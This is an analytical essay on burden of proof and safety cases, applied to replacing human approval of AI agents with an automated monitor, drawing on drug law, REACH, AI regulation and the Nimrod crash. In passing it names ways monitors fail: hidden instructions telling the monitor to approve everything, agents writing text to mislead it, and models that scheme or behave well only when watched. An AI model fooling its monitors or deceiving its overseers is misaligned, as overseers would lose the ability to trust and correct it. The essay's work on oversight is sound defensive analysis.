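The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, has no quarrel with the weak form. He thinks it is close to a truism, but useful against people who demand certainty before they will act. (Nearly a fifth of Americans in one survey wanted no costly steps on global warming until people were sure it was a problem.)

He objects that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may mean burning more coal. The strong form would also prohibit both keeping the American limit on arsenic in drinking water at 50 parts per billion and cutting it to 10. The proposed cut might have saved between five and about 110 lives a year, but the head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the cost would close some local water systems and leave people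 drinking from private wells with even more arsenic.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. One cause is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than missing an equal gain, which makes the dangers of something new more vivid than the dangers people already live with. People could easily see a monitor's first serious miss as a loss the monitor caused, while treating the dangerous commands that tired staff approve every week as normal. At the rates in Anthropic's test of its coding classifier, keeping human reviewers while waiting for better evidence would let through about 750 more of every 1,000 dangerous commands than switching to the monitor would.

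### Steel's reply

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this kind of criticism the dilemma objection, which holds that the principle's weak form is trivial and its strong form contradicts itself. He rejects several standard replies. One is to ignore any danger for which the evidence falls below a fixed minimum, but the contradiction returns whenever the evidence for the precaution's own harms also reaches that minimum. Another is to consider only the danger that prompted the precaution, as when a surgeon gives antibiotics to prevent an infection and ignores the growth of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to leave out a plausible and serious harm.

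In his own reply, he treats the principle as a template with three blanks: how bad the possible harm is, how much evidence there is for it, and what precaution to take. People fill in the blanks for each decision, subject to proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would first fix a safety target and then look for the least demanding evidence requirement that gives a consistent answer.

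Suppose the developer's committee wants no more than one serious violation a year to reach a live customer database. It might first reject any arrangement that could possibly miss that target. This rule is inconsistent because it excludes both the monitor and human approval, since people could miss violations too. A less sensitive rule might exclude any arrangement with at least a 10% chance of missing the target. If tests put that chance at 30% for the monitor and 5% for human approval, the committee can keep human approval without contradicting the rule. If both chances are above 10%, the committee needs another precaution, such as having the agents work on a copy of the database. On grounds of efficiency, it would choose the copy over shutting the agents down.

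This answers the charge that precaution must contradict itself, but it leaves the committee to choose the safety target, and a different target could reverse the decision. The cost rule has the same weakness. Consistency adds a check that works even when people can't agree on values. A critic who rejects the monitor because it might miss something has to apply the same test to whatever would replace it.

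### Running a monitor and relying on it

Sunstein's objection conflicts much less with the demand for evidence if running a monitor is treated separately from relying on it. In the following example, agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions a year under the present permissions. Staff stop 60% of the dangerous actions they review, and the monitor stops 50%, including half of those that staff would miss. Wider permissions double the attempts.

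| Arrangement | Dangerous actions attempted | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approval only | 1,000 | 400 |
| Staff approval and the monitor | 1,000 | 200 |
| The monitor only | 1,000 | 500 |
| The monitor only, with wider permissions | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The monitor is mediocre in every row, but adding it to staff approval halves the number of dangerous actions that get through, from 400 to 200 a year. A rule that banned its use until someone proved that it catches 99% would therefore result in 200 extra dangerous actions for each year of testing. Using the same monitor to justify dropping staff approval and widening permissions raises the number from 400 to 1,000, so that decision should require strong evidence. Just running the monitor should require only some reason to think it catches anything, and knowing that its false alarms and running costs are bearable.

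An imperfect monitor is better than none, so its weaknesses aren't a reason to turn it off. But this doesn't justify wider permissions, because a developer defending them has to compare the monitor with what it would replace.

### Monitors that make staff less careful

The second row of the table depends on the assumption that staff work just as carefully when the monitor is on. But if they believe that something else is checking the agents, they may approve commands after a glance, and the developer will then be relying on the monitor without having decided to.

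Let *h*₁ be the share of dangerous actions that staff stop without the monitor, *h*₂ the share they stop with it running, and *m* the share of the remainder that the monitor catches. The monitor reduces the number that get through only if

(1 − h₂) × (1 − m) < 1 − h₁

With *h*₁ at 60% and *m* at 50%, the two sides are equal when *h*₂ is 20%, so staff would have to become far more careless before the monitor did harm overall. But if the monitor catches only 10% of what staff miss, the break-even point is about 56%, and a fall from 60% to 55% would already leave the developer slightly worse off than with no monitor. A weak monitor is therefore the most likely to do harm, even though it is the easiest to dismiss as a harmless extra.

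When staff catch very little, a monitor can do little harm by making them less attentive. If they stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, any monitor that catches more than that by itself is an improvement, even if the staff stop paying attention altogether.

The developer can measure the effect by planting dangerous commands for two groups of staff, one with the monitor and one without. If the share that staff catch fell from 60% to 20%, a couple of dozen commands in each group would show it. Reliably detecting a fall to 55% would take about 1,500 in each, which is a lot of work to justify a monitor that catches so little. It may be easier to protect people's attention, for instance by hiding the monitor's verdict until they have made their own decision. A developer who says "we are only running it" is partly making a claim about how staff behave, and the developer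 is the one who can check that claim.

### American drug law after 1962

American drug law has placed the burden of proof on producers for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traces the present rules to the scandal over thalidomide, a sleeping pill from the German firm Chemie Grünenthal that was linked to malformations in thousands of babies in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market. After Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962, manufacturers had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also require companies to wait for the FDA's approval, whereas applications previously took effect automatically unless the agency objected in time.

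The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section requires the government to refuse an application if the company hasn't tested the drug's safety by all methods reasonably applicable, if the results "do not show" that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. Nobody has to show that the drug is dangerous. A drug with a clean record from weak tests is refused on the first ground, which resembles Mayo's severity requirement. To show effectiveness, the company needs "substantial evidence", meaning adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims.

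The default is different at other stages. A company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after sending the agency its safety information, unless the agency orders a halt. Because these trials are small and closely supervised, the law allows them on weaker evidence of safety than it requires for general sale. After approval, the burden of production moves to the agency, which needs new evidence to withdraw a drug. It can do so without proving harm if the old and new evidence together no longer show that the drug is safe. The agency's parent department can also suspend approval immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

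Even when the law fixes who bears the burden of proof, people still argue over how much evidence is enough. The FDA used to usually expect two good trials. In June 2026 it issued draft guidance that makes one trial with confirmatory evidence the normal route. That evidence can include trials of the same drug for a related disease, or the record of similar drugs. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the legal standard stays the same, but that the agency may now have to justify asking for a second trial.

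The draft also ties the strength of evidence needed to how likely the drug was to work before the trial. Suppose a trial gives a positive result for 90% of effective drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. A positive result is then 36 times as likely if the drug works. If the drug had a 50% chance of working before the trial, one positive result leaves a 2.7% chance that it is useless. If it had a 5% chance of working, one positive result leaves about a 35% chance that it is useless, and a second lowers that to 1.4%. Arnold & Porter report that the agency would accept weaker statistical results for promising drugs and might ask for stronger ones for drugs that seem unlikely to work.

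Caution can do harm here as well. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, a second trial that takes two years leads to 2,000 deaths the drug would have prevented. Economists call the delay drug lag, and Sunstein uses it as his most familiar example of harmful precaution. He asks whether it is more precautionary to require long testing or not to. A regulator also finds it harder to see the harm of refusing a good drug than the harm of approving a bad one. Patients injured by a drug can often be identified, but those who would have lived if the drug had been on sale look like ordinary victims of their disease, so no one records their deaths as the result of a regulator's error.

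### Chemicals under REACH

The European Union's 2006 chemicals law, REACH, divides the burden of proof according to how much of a substance a company sells and how dangerous it seems. Before REACH, about 100,000 substances already on the market could stay there unless the authorities showed that they posed a risk, and the authorities assessed very few of them.

Under a legal rule headed "No data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must now register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its properties and hazards. The data requirements grow with the tonnage, and from ten tonnes a year the company generally must also assess the risks and explain how users can control them.

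Registration doesn't mean that the agency has found the substance safe. For substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer, the EU can forbid every use it hasn't authorised. To get an authorisation, a company must show that it adequately controls the risk or, failing that, that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict other substances, the authorities must make the case that the risk is unacceptable.

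| Rule | What the producer must show | To whom | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Safety, and effectiveness from well-controlled studies | The FDA | No sale |
| REACH registration | Data on properties and hazards, with more for larger quantities | European Chemicals Agency | No sale above one tonne a year |
| REACH authorisation | Adequate control, or benefits that outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative | European Commission, advised by the agency | No use after a set date |
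| REACH restriction | Nothing at first, since the authorities must show an unacceptable risk | European Commission | Sale continues |

REACH also let companies that signed up in time go on selling existing substances while they collected data. The deadlines were in 2010, 2013 and 2018, with the largest quantities due first. A company that has already dropped human approval for its agents could similarly be allowed to continue until a fixed date, when it would have to produce test results or return to human approval.

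### Proposals to do the same for AI

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that developers of advanced AI must show regulators that certain risks are below set limits. The regulators would choose the risks and the limits. Its illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control or for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society hasn't prepared for. The proposal is modeled on nuclear power, where developers must show that a reactor design's expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years.

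Developers could offer evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company itself, such as its security and emergency plans. One suggested test, which would suit an oversight component well, uses a set of, say, 100 models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, though an unknown number of them follow instructions only when their inputs suggest that someone is watching. The developer has to identify those models with tools that examine their internal workings. A tool that did so repeatedly, in many settings, would have passed a severe test. In 2024 no such tool existed, and *Affirmative safety* acknowledges that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

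People had already argued over a less detailed version of the idea in 2023, when outside groups were beginning to test models for dangerous abilities. Some people in AI safety feared that a model would be considered safe whenever those testers found nothing. They wanted developers to be required to provide evidence of safety, as drug companies are, and a government body to review it.

Critics replied that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. They thought demanding one makes sense when engineers understand which designs are safe and someone might be tempted to use a different design. Without that understanding, they argued, demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt amounts to banning AI development. Supporters answered that they were asking for evidence, not a mathematical proof, and that the evidence could come from the training process as well as from tests. They conceded that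 no one yet had concrete criteria, but thought it was better to err on the side of caution until someone did.

That last answer supports a good part of the critics' argument. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the requirement would probably act as a ban on very capable models for now. By the rule of three, meeting it through tests alone would take about 300,000 representative trials without a failure, and nobody can run realistic trials of a global catastrophe. The illustrative limits also don't specify a period, so they could apply to a year or to a model's whole lifetime. Nuclear engineers can estimate the probability of very rare accidents by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but AI developers have no comparable method.

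The objection is much weaker against smaller claims. For example, a developer can easily run the 299 planted violations needed to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%. If the evidence required grows with the permissions, as it grows with tonnage under REACH, the rule stops only uses for which nobody can yet provide the evidence. Whether it should stop those uses depends on how much harm a failure would do.

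Some people who agreed with the proposal disliked the comparison with drugs, because the FDA has a reputation for keeping good medicines from patients. They preferred a comparison with aviation, whose regulators are widely respected. One reply was that too much caution mostly costs money in aviation but kills people in medicine, and that AI regulators will also risk being either too strict or too lenient. This seems right for a monitor that would replace tired reviewers, since rejecting it would let more violations through.

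Another objection is that strict rules might hold back a responsible developer and let a careless one get there first. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. A law that binds every developer in a country removes this problem among them, but it doesn't restrain developers elsewhere. Another worry was that if a law equated safety with passing a fixed set of behavioural tests, companies would have little reason to look for deception that those tests can't detect. Supporters therefore wanted regulators to stay flexible about what kinds of evidence they accept.

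### Where AI law puts the burden now

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law that makes developers wait for approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a new drug.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making developers show safety. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer that thinks its model is an exception has to make the case. Developers of models in this class must test them and protect them against theft, assess and reduce the serious risks, and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to release a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer therefore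 largely bears the burden of production, while the Commission has to establish a breach before it can fine the developer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it doesn't obviously break the law.

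A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, so developers have no formal duty to show safety. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October, Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, described the result as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. When the standard is unpublished, a developer may face a heavy burden of proof without knowing what would meet it, which removes the main advantage of settling the burden in advance.

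All these rules apply to models or the companies that make them. None requires official approval before a developer replaces human review with a monitor, so that decision remains mostly with the company.

### Two decisions without an observed failure

Companies can also place the burden on themselves, and Anthropic has twice treated a risk threshold as relevant without waiting for a failure. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards than it had used before, meant for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in each earlier model but could not rule it out in Opus 4, so it applied the stricter safeguards without having established that the model had the ability.

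Anthropic treated inconclusive data as a reason for more protection, whereas at the teleconference before the Challenger launch such data became a reason to go ahead. The difference was that Anthropic needed support for the claim that the model could do without the stricter safeguards. The decision also passes Steel's test fairly easily. The new safeguards made the model's weights harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of answers about weapons, and neither measure threatens a harm on the scale of the one it guards against. Anthropic could still sell the model, so the precaution was much less burdensome than withholding it. A more burdensome precaution would have needed a stronger reason than being unable to rule out the danger.

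The second decision concerned the speed of AI research. Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 set a threshold for AI that could fit two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A company that waited to observe the acceleration might have little time left to prepare, so there is a good case for accepting a forecast as evidence.

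This threshold triggers fewer automatic requirements than the earlier one. The February policy replaced most of the fixed safeguard levels with a call for a "strong argument" that the risks are under control. For accelerated research, it listed plans such as closer monitoring of internal development and systematic checks of the models' alignment. Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its board and a separate trust must approve some decisions, and the policy calls for outside review in certain circumstances. Otherwise, Anthropic's leadership decides whether the company's argument is strong enough.

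## What a safety case must show when the record is clean

In several dangerous industries, the operator must write a safety case, which sets out why a system is acceptably safe. Nuclear licensing in Britain has required safety cases since 1965, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, the British armed forces' air safety regulator. Offshore oil companies have had to write them since 1992, after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The podcast *The Safety of Work* describes the central idea as a shift in the burden of proof. Regulators know too little about a plant to control it themselves, so the company has to convince them that it is managing safety properly.

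Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". A developer whose monitor has no known misses has some evidence for such a proof but hasn't yet made an argument from it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a top claim, for example that a reactor is safe to restart with its graphite in its present condition and to run for a certain number of years. The writers state the claim's context, which is the equipment, setting and period it covers. They break the claim into smaller and smaller subclaims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as a test result or an inspection report. The argument is the reasoning that connects one level to the next. The Office for Nuclear Regulation holds that every claim needs evidence, and that evidence has no value until somebody links it to a claim.

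Engineers often draw this as a diagram. One common notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, uses the terms above. Another, Goal Structuring Notation, calls the claims "goals" and the evidence "solutions", and adds "strategies", which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation.

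Leaving out the argument is an easy mistake in either notation. Feakins and colleagues find it in a published safety case template for AI, which cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim. "The monitor is reliable, because it caught forty out of forty" also lacks that explanation.

### A small case for the monitor

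Suppose the developer wants its agents to edit project files without a person's approval. The context is the current agent model, the current version of the monitor, project files only, and the next twelve months. The top claim is that, on average, no more than ten violations a year will go unstopped. Three subclaims support it.

1. The agents will commit no more than 1,000 violations in the year.
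2. The monitor will flag at least 99% of them.
3. Someone will stop or reverse every violation that the monitor flags.

The argument is simple arithmetic, since 1% of 1,000 is ten. But the third subclaim is about staff, because even a perfect monitor is little use if nobody opens its alerts until the following week. The monitor's record has no bearing on that subclaim.

The clean record belongs under the second subclaim. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates the measured claim, which the evidence establishes directly, from the useful claim that people want to draw from it. Here the measured claim is that the monitor flagged all forty violations that people found by other means. The useful claim is about next year's violations, including those that nobody will find. To get from the measured claim to the useful one, the developer needs at least four further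 claims.

| Further claim | What would support it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of the relevant kinds occurred | The forty cases, sorted by kind and severity | All forty may have been minor |
| People would have noticed the monitor's misses | Staged violations, with the monitor's alerts hidden from staff | Subtle violations may leave no visible damage |
| Future use will resemble past use | A comparison of tasks, permissions and session lengths | A person approved the agents' actions last year and won't next year |
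| The agents' model hasn't changed | Version records, and a rule that the case lapses when the model changes | The developer upgrades its models every few months |

The forty cases settle part of the first claim because they show that the monitor had something to catch. But if none of them was a leak of private data, the record is no evidence about leaks.

The developer can measure the second claim by staging violations in ordinary sessions and counting how many staff report. If staff report a share *d* of violations, the chance that *N* misses produce no report is (1 − *d*)^*N*. When *d* is 20%, fourteen misses would produce at least one report more than 95% of the time, so a clean record makes fourteen or more misses implausible. When *d* is 2%, it takes 149 misses to reach the same probability. The top claim allows only ten misses a year, so at either rate the developer could exceed its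 target without a single report.

The third claim is the hardest to support because the decision itself makes it partly false. The monitor earned its record while people were also approving the agents' actions. Those people refused some actions that the agents will now be able to carry out, and users may give the agents different work once they know that nobody is checking. A trial on a few projects would give better evidence than the old record. The fourth claim holds only for a limited time. Ariane 4's software, for example, failed when engineers reused it on Ariane 5.

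Even if all four claims hold, catching 40 out of 40 violations shows only that the miss rate is about 7% or less, which would let through up to 72 violations a year instead of 10. The developer must either find more evidence, such as the 299 planted violations needed for a 1% limit, or make a weaker top claim.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For example, "All forty violations were obvious" is a reason to doubt the step from the monitor's record to its miss rate. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, think people in AI often use such cases with too little scepticism. Their method, Assurance 2.0, makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case.

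In Assurance 2.0, the subclaims at each step should normally guarantee the claim above them, so any gap in the reasoning has to appear as a further claim that someone can challenge. The four claims in the table are of this sort. Besides checking that evidence supports a claim, the assessor asks how much it adds to what people already believed and whether it would support the opposite claim equally well, which is close to asking for a likelihood ratio.

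Anyone reviewing the safety case can add a defeater, which the developer must then either refute or openly accept as a remaining risk. If a reviewer objects that the forty cases were all obvious, staff would read them to check. If fifteen are subtle, the objection is wrong. If none are, the developer can plant some subtle violations, or limit the claim to obvious ones and state who has accepted the risk from the rest. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so that a later reviewer with the same concern can find the answer.

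Some assessors begin with the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute each way it could be true, a method called eliminative argumentation. This is appealing for a component with a clean record because it gets people thinking about how misses could have stayed hidden.

Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be indefeasible, meaning that the assessors can't conceive of new information that would change their judgement. This standard is demanding, but it depends on what the assessors can imagine. A team that has never considered that agents might write text to mislead the monitor won't count that possibility as a reason for doubt. A critic, meanwhile, can always suggest that some unknown kind of violation exists, and no developer can refute that. The standard therefore works best for specific doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask for separate judgements of how safe the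 system is and how sure the assessors are, and a general worry about the unknown belongs in the second.

The search for defeaters also divides the burden of proof on each point sensibly, because a critic has to support a specific doubt before the developer has to answer it.

### What can stand beside the record

Engineers do hazard analysis, the search for circumstances in which a system could do harm, before anything has gone wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check the system against its safety requirements. They trace the system failures to flaws in the requirements, which arose because somebody overlooked or misjudged a hazard. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers hadn't accounted for the likelihood and danger of a fault in a single sensor.

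A hazard analysis of the monitor might identify sessions too long for it to read in full, instructions hidden in a file that tell it to approve everything, or commands that finish running before it has judged them. Some of these may never have happened, in which case the clean record is not evidence of how the monitor would handle them.

Evidence about design and training shows whether there is reason to expect the monitor to work. It covers who labelled the training examples, whether those included subtle violations, and whether the monitor can see everything the agent does. It should also establish that nobody trained the agents on the monitor's verdicts.

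Planted violations test the kinds of case the hazard analysis identified, including kinds that haven't yet occurred in real use. Independent reviewers can then look for what the developer left out. The Military Aviation Authority reproduces a list of common traps by the engineer Tim Kelly, who observes that organisations recognise the skill of writing a safety case but often forget the skill of criticising one.

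Limits on damage help even if the miss rate is much worse than anyone thinks. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, and if they can't, they make it less likely or less severe. The developer could keep hourly backups of the project files so staff can undo any edit, or block the agents' access to customer data with a simple rule-checking program. Such limits matter because, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, testing a system without understanding how it works gives "very low confidence".

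British safety law requires operators to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means making further improvements until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A clean record can't meet this requirement by itself, and neither can meeting a numerical target. The Office for Nuclear Regulation lists the belief that a numerical target is enough among the common faults of safety cases. Under this rule, if hourly backups cost almost nothing, the developer should have them even if the monitor already meets its target of ten violations a year.

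### When the evidence shares an assumption

Suppose the developer has three good results: the forty catches, a set of planted violations and a held-out test. Suppose also that an adequate monitor would certainly pass each, while an inadequate one would have a 10% chance of passing each. If the results are independent, all three are 1,000 times as likely with an adequate monitor as with an inadequate one, far more than the ratio of 111 the committee needed in the earlier example.

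But staff wrote the planted violations, labelled the held-out examples and checked the forty cases. Suppose that one inadequate monitor in ten is inadequate because it misses a kind of violation that staff don't recognise either. That monitor would pass everything. The chance that an inadequate monitor passes all three is now

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.101

and the ratio drops from 1,000 to about 9.9. More results of the same sort hardly help, because the ratio can never rise above 10 however many the developer collects. Evidence that doesn't depend on staff recognising the violation is worth much more. An automatic log of every file changed outside the folder that the user named might be such a source. If a clean log is twelve times as likely with an adequate monitor, adding it takes the total to about 119, enough for the committee.

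Different branches of the case can also share an assumption. The developer might calculate its figure of 1,000 violations from the monitor's own alerts, by assuming that last year's 990 correct alerts caught 99% of violations. If the monitor actually misses half, there were 1,980 violations and 990 of them got past it. The first subclaim, about the agents, therefore fails whenever the second, about the monitor, does.

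Safety engineers face this problem when they add backup systems. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects five levels of defence, from preventing faults to limiting the effects of a radioactive release, with each as independent of the others as practicable. Bloomfield and Rushby think adding a second, differently built component probably makes a system much safer but does not add as much confidence to its safety case.

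### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All fourteen people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the accident and the aircraft's safety case. According to the Military Aviation Authority's summary of the findings, fuel most probably overflowed through a valve during refuelling, ran back along the fuselage and seeped into a compartment containing a very hot pipe. The valve and the pipe were both working as designed.

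The Nimrod already had a safety case, which took nearly four years of work, ending in March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave concluded that it was fatally undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork about something they thought they already knew.

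The Military Aviation Authority lists the errors in the Nimrod safety case. The safety case said that a fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment, but there was none there. It treated the hot pipe as in use only while the engines were starting, when crews used it throughout the flight. It relied on insulation that had gaps and was in poor condition in places. It put leaks from fuel couplings at one in a million flying hours, although there had been about thirty a year in 1988 and operational aircraft were leaking about once a fortnight by 2006. If the one-in-a-million figure was meant for a whole aircraft, thirty leaks a year would have required more than 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night.

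So the 30 years were not a clean record. Leaks happened and maintenance crews noticed them, but the information didn't reach the safety case. The record looked good only if every safe return counted as a success, much as NASA's record did before Challenger. Even by that standard it wasn't perfect, because the RAF had lost other Nimrods from different causes. The aircraft was also not in the condition in 2006 that its designers had assumed. Anyone who had written out the four further claims from the monitor's case would have had to ask about leaks, and the maintenance crews could have answered.

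Writing out the claims wouldn't have been enough. The Nimrod safety case did state that something would put out a fire, but it was wrong about what was in the compartment. Someone had to inspect the compartment. The Military Aviation Authority notes that crews at the Nimrod's base didn't know the safety case existed, and that only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

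The Nimrod safety case is worth learning from because its errors could have been found with little effort before the crash. The crash itself is a weaker reason, since an inquiry that starts from a crash will usually find faults in the paperwork, and plenty of aircraft with equally careless safety cases have presumably never crashed. A team that decides to drop human approval and then writes a safety case for its monitor is in much the same position as the team that wrote the Nimrod's, and could just as easily describe an alert system that nobody has switched on.

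### Arguing from tests or from design

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that current safety cases for AI depend too heavily on finding nothing wrong. In the papers they criticise, a system counts as safe to deploy because its developer "cannot find issues" with it at that point. Aerospace engineers also test their products, for example against bird strikes. But Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe because its engineers made decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and that not crashing during testing is only part of that.

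One proposal is for AI safety cases to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. Its sample case starts with the goal that a system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact, then divides that goal by hazard. One hazard is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and the other is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer would give evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. Early decisions could include what to leave out of the training data, or whether to use a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

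They acknowledge that some of the work they criticise mentions earlier stages, and they call its testing methods rigorous. They also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their history in other industries. That justification no longer holds if the researchers don't adopt the methods those industries used.

AI researchers can fairly reply that they lack a theory of design for trained models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers usually build a system to a precise specification, whereas developers train a language model on a simple objective such as predicting text and discover its abilities afterwards. An engine designer can calculate roughly what a bird will do to a fan blade, but nobody can calculate from a training recipe whether the resulting model will hide its goals.

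The sample case has this difficulty too. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method as an example of risk reduction. According to OpenAI and Apollo Research, it cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Developers choose the method during development, but the only evidence that it works comes from testing the model afterwards. If the model recognised those tests, the evidence from development is in doubt for the same reason as any other clean result.

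This reply explains why developers rely on tests, but it doesn't make the tests any stronger. An AI developer with no design theory has less evidence than an aircraft maker and should claim less. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with more dangerous capabilities.

The reply is also weaker for a monitor than for the model it watches. Developers can't predict everything a monitor will miss, but they understand many of the decisions around it. They know what backups do, what an agent without a password can't reach, and why they shouldn't train agents on the monitor's verdicts. They can already argue for safety from these decisions, and it would be odd to leave that argument out because the monitor's neural network is hard to understand.

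### Does arguing for safety make people overconfident?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the whole approach. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Her best-known criticism follows from that definition and is that people asked to show that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A message in a mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), applies a version of her point to regulators, who may adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they ought to be opposing them.

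Defenders of safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) answers that a good case also examines why the system might be unsafe. The mailing-list message *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* argues that an assessor reading the same documents under another certification system would be just as prone to bias.

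A manager who sees forty out of forty and no safety case is hardly protected against wishful thinking, but a safety case fixes its conclusion before the work begins, and good intentions may not be enough to offset that. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. It seems wiser to have someone else argue the opposite claim, as in the counter-cases Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. For the monitor, a second team with full access to the transcripts could try to show that the miss rate is above 1%, and the committee would read both cases.

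Leveson also wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a bold statement. The comparison is hard to interpret because governments have often imposed safety cases on industries that were already dangerous, sometimes straight after a disaster.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

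The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar complaint about AI companies in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He argues that writing a safety case would harm researchers' thinking because they would have to argue that their model is safe. The effect would be worse at a company that wanted to look as good as possible and very likely wouldn't stop if the argument failed. He would prefer companies to publish risk reports and have outside experts without conflicts of interest review them. These reports would include the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents and employees' views, but wouldn't need to include a verdict on how high the risk is.

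The essay *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests that a very demanding safety case might have to show a total existential risk of less than 0.25% over a company's lifetime, and that companies probably won't manage this.

Greenblatt himself raises the main objection, which is that developers should bear the burden of proof, yet a risk report seems to let them proceed without a good reason to think doing so is safe. Evidence will probably be scarce, and companies can avoid looking for more. It then matters a great deal whether the public conclusion is that the company can't show safety, which sounds like a reason to pause, or that nobody has compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue.

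He agrees that the burden should be on developers, but he predicts that companies will write bad safety cases and that pointing out that a case is bad won't persuade anyone to take strong action. He also thinks that employees would be less likely to look for signs of danger. As a compromise, he suggests that a company might include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise, and should say so when it can no longer make a convincing one.

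Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They say Greenblatt has rediscovered an old complaint about "paper safety", which applies to bad cases. A contributor to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of expert opinions, says that trying to write a comprehensive case was useful because it led them to the neglected problem of how to build a group of AI models whose misalignment is uncorrelated, so that they don't all fail together.

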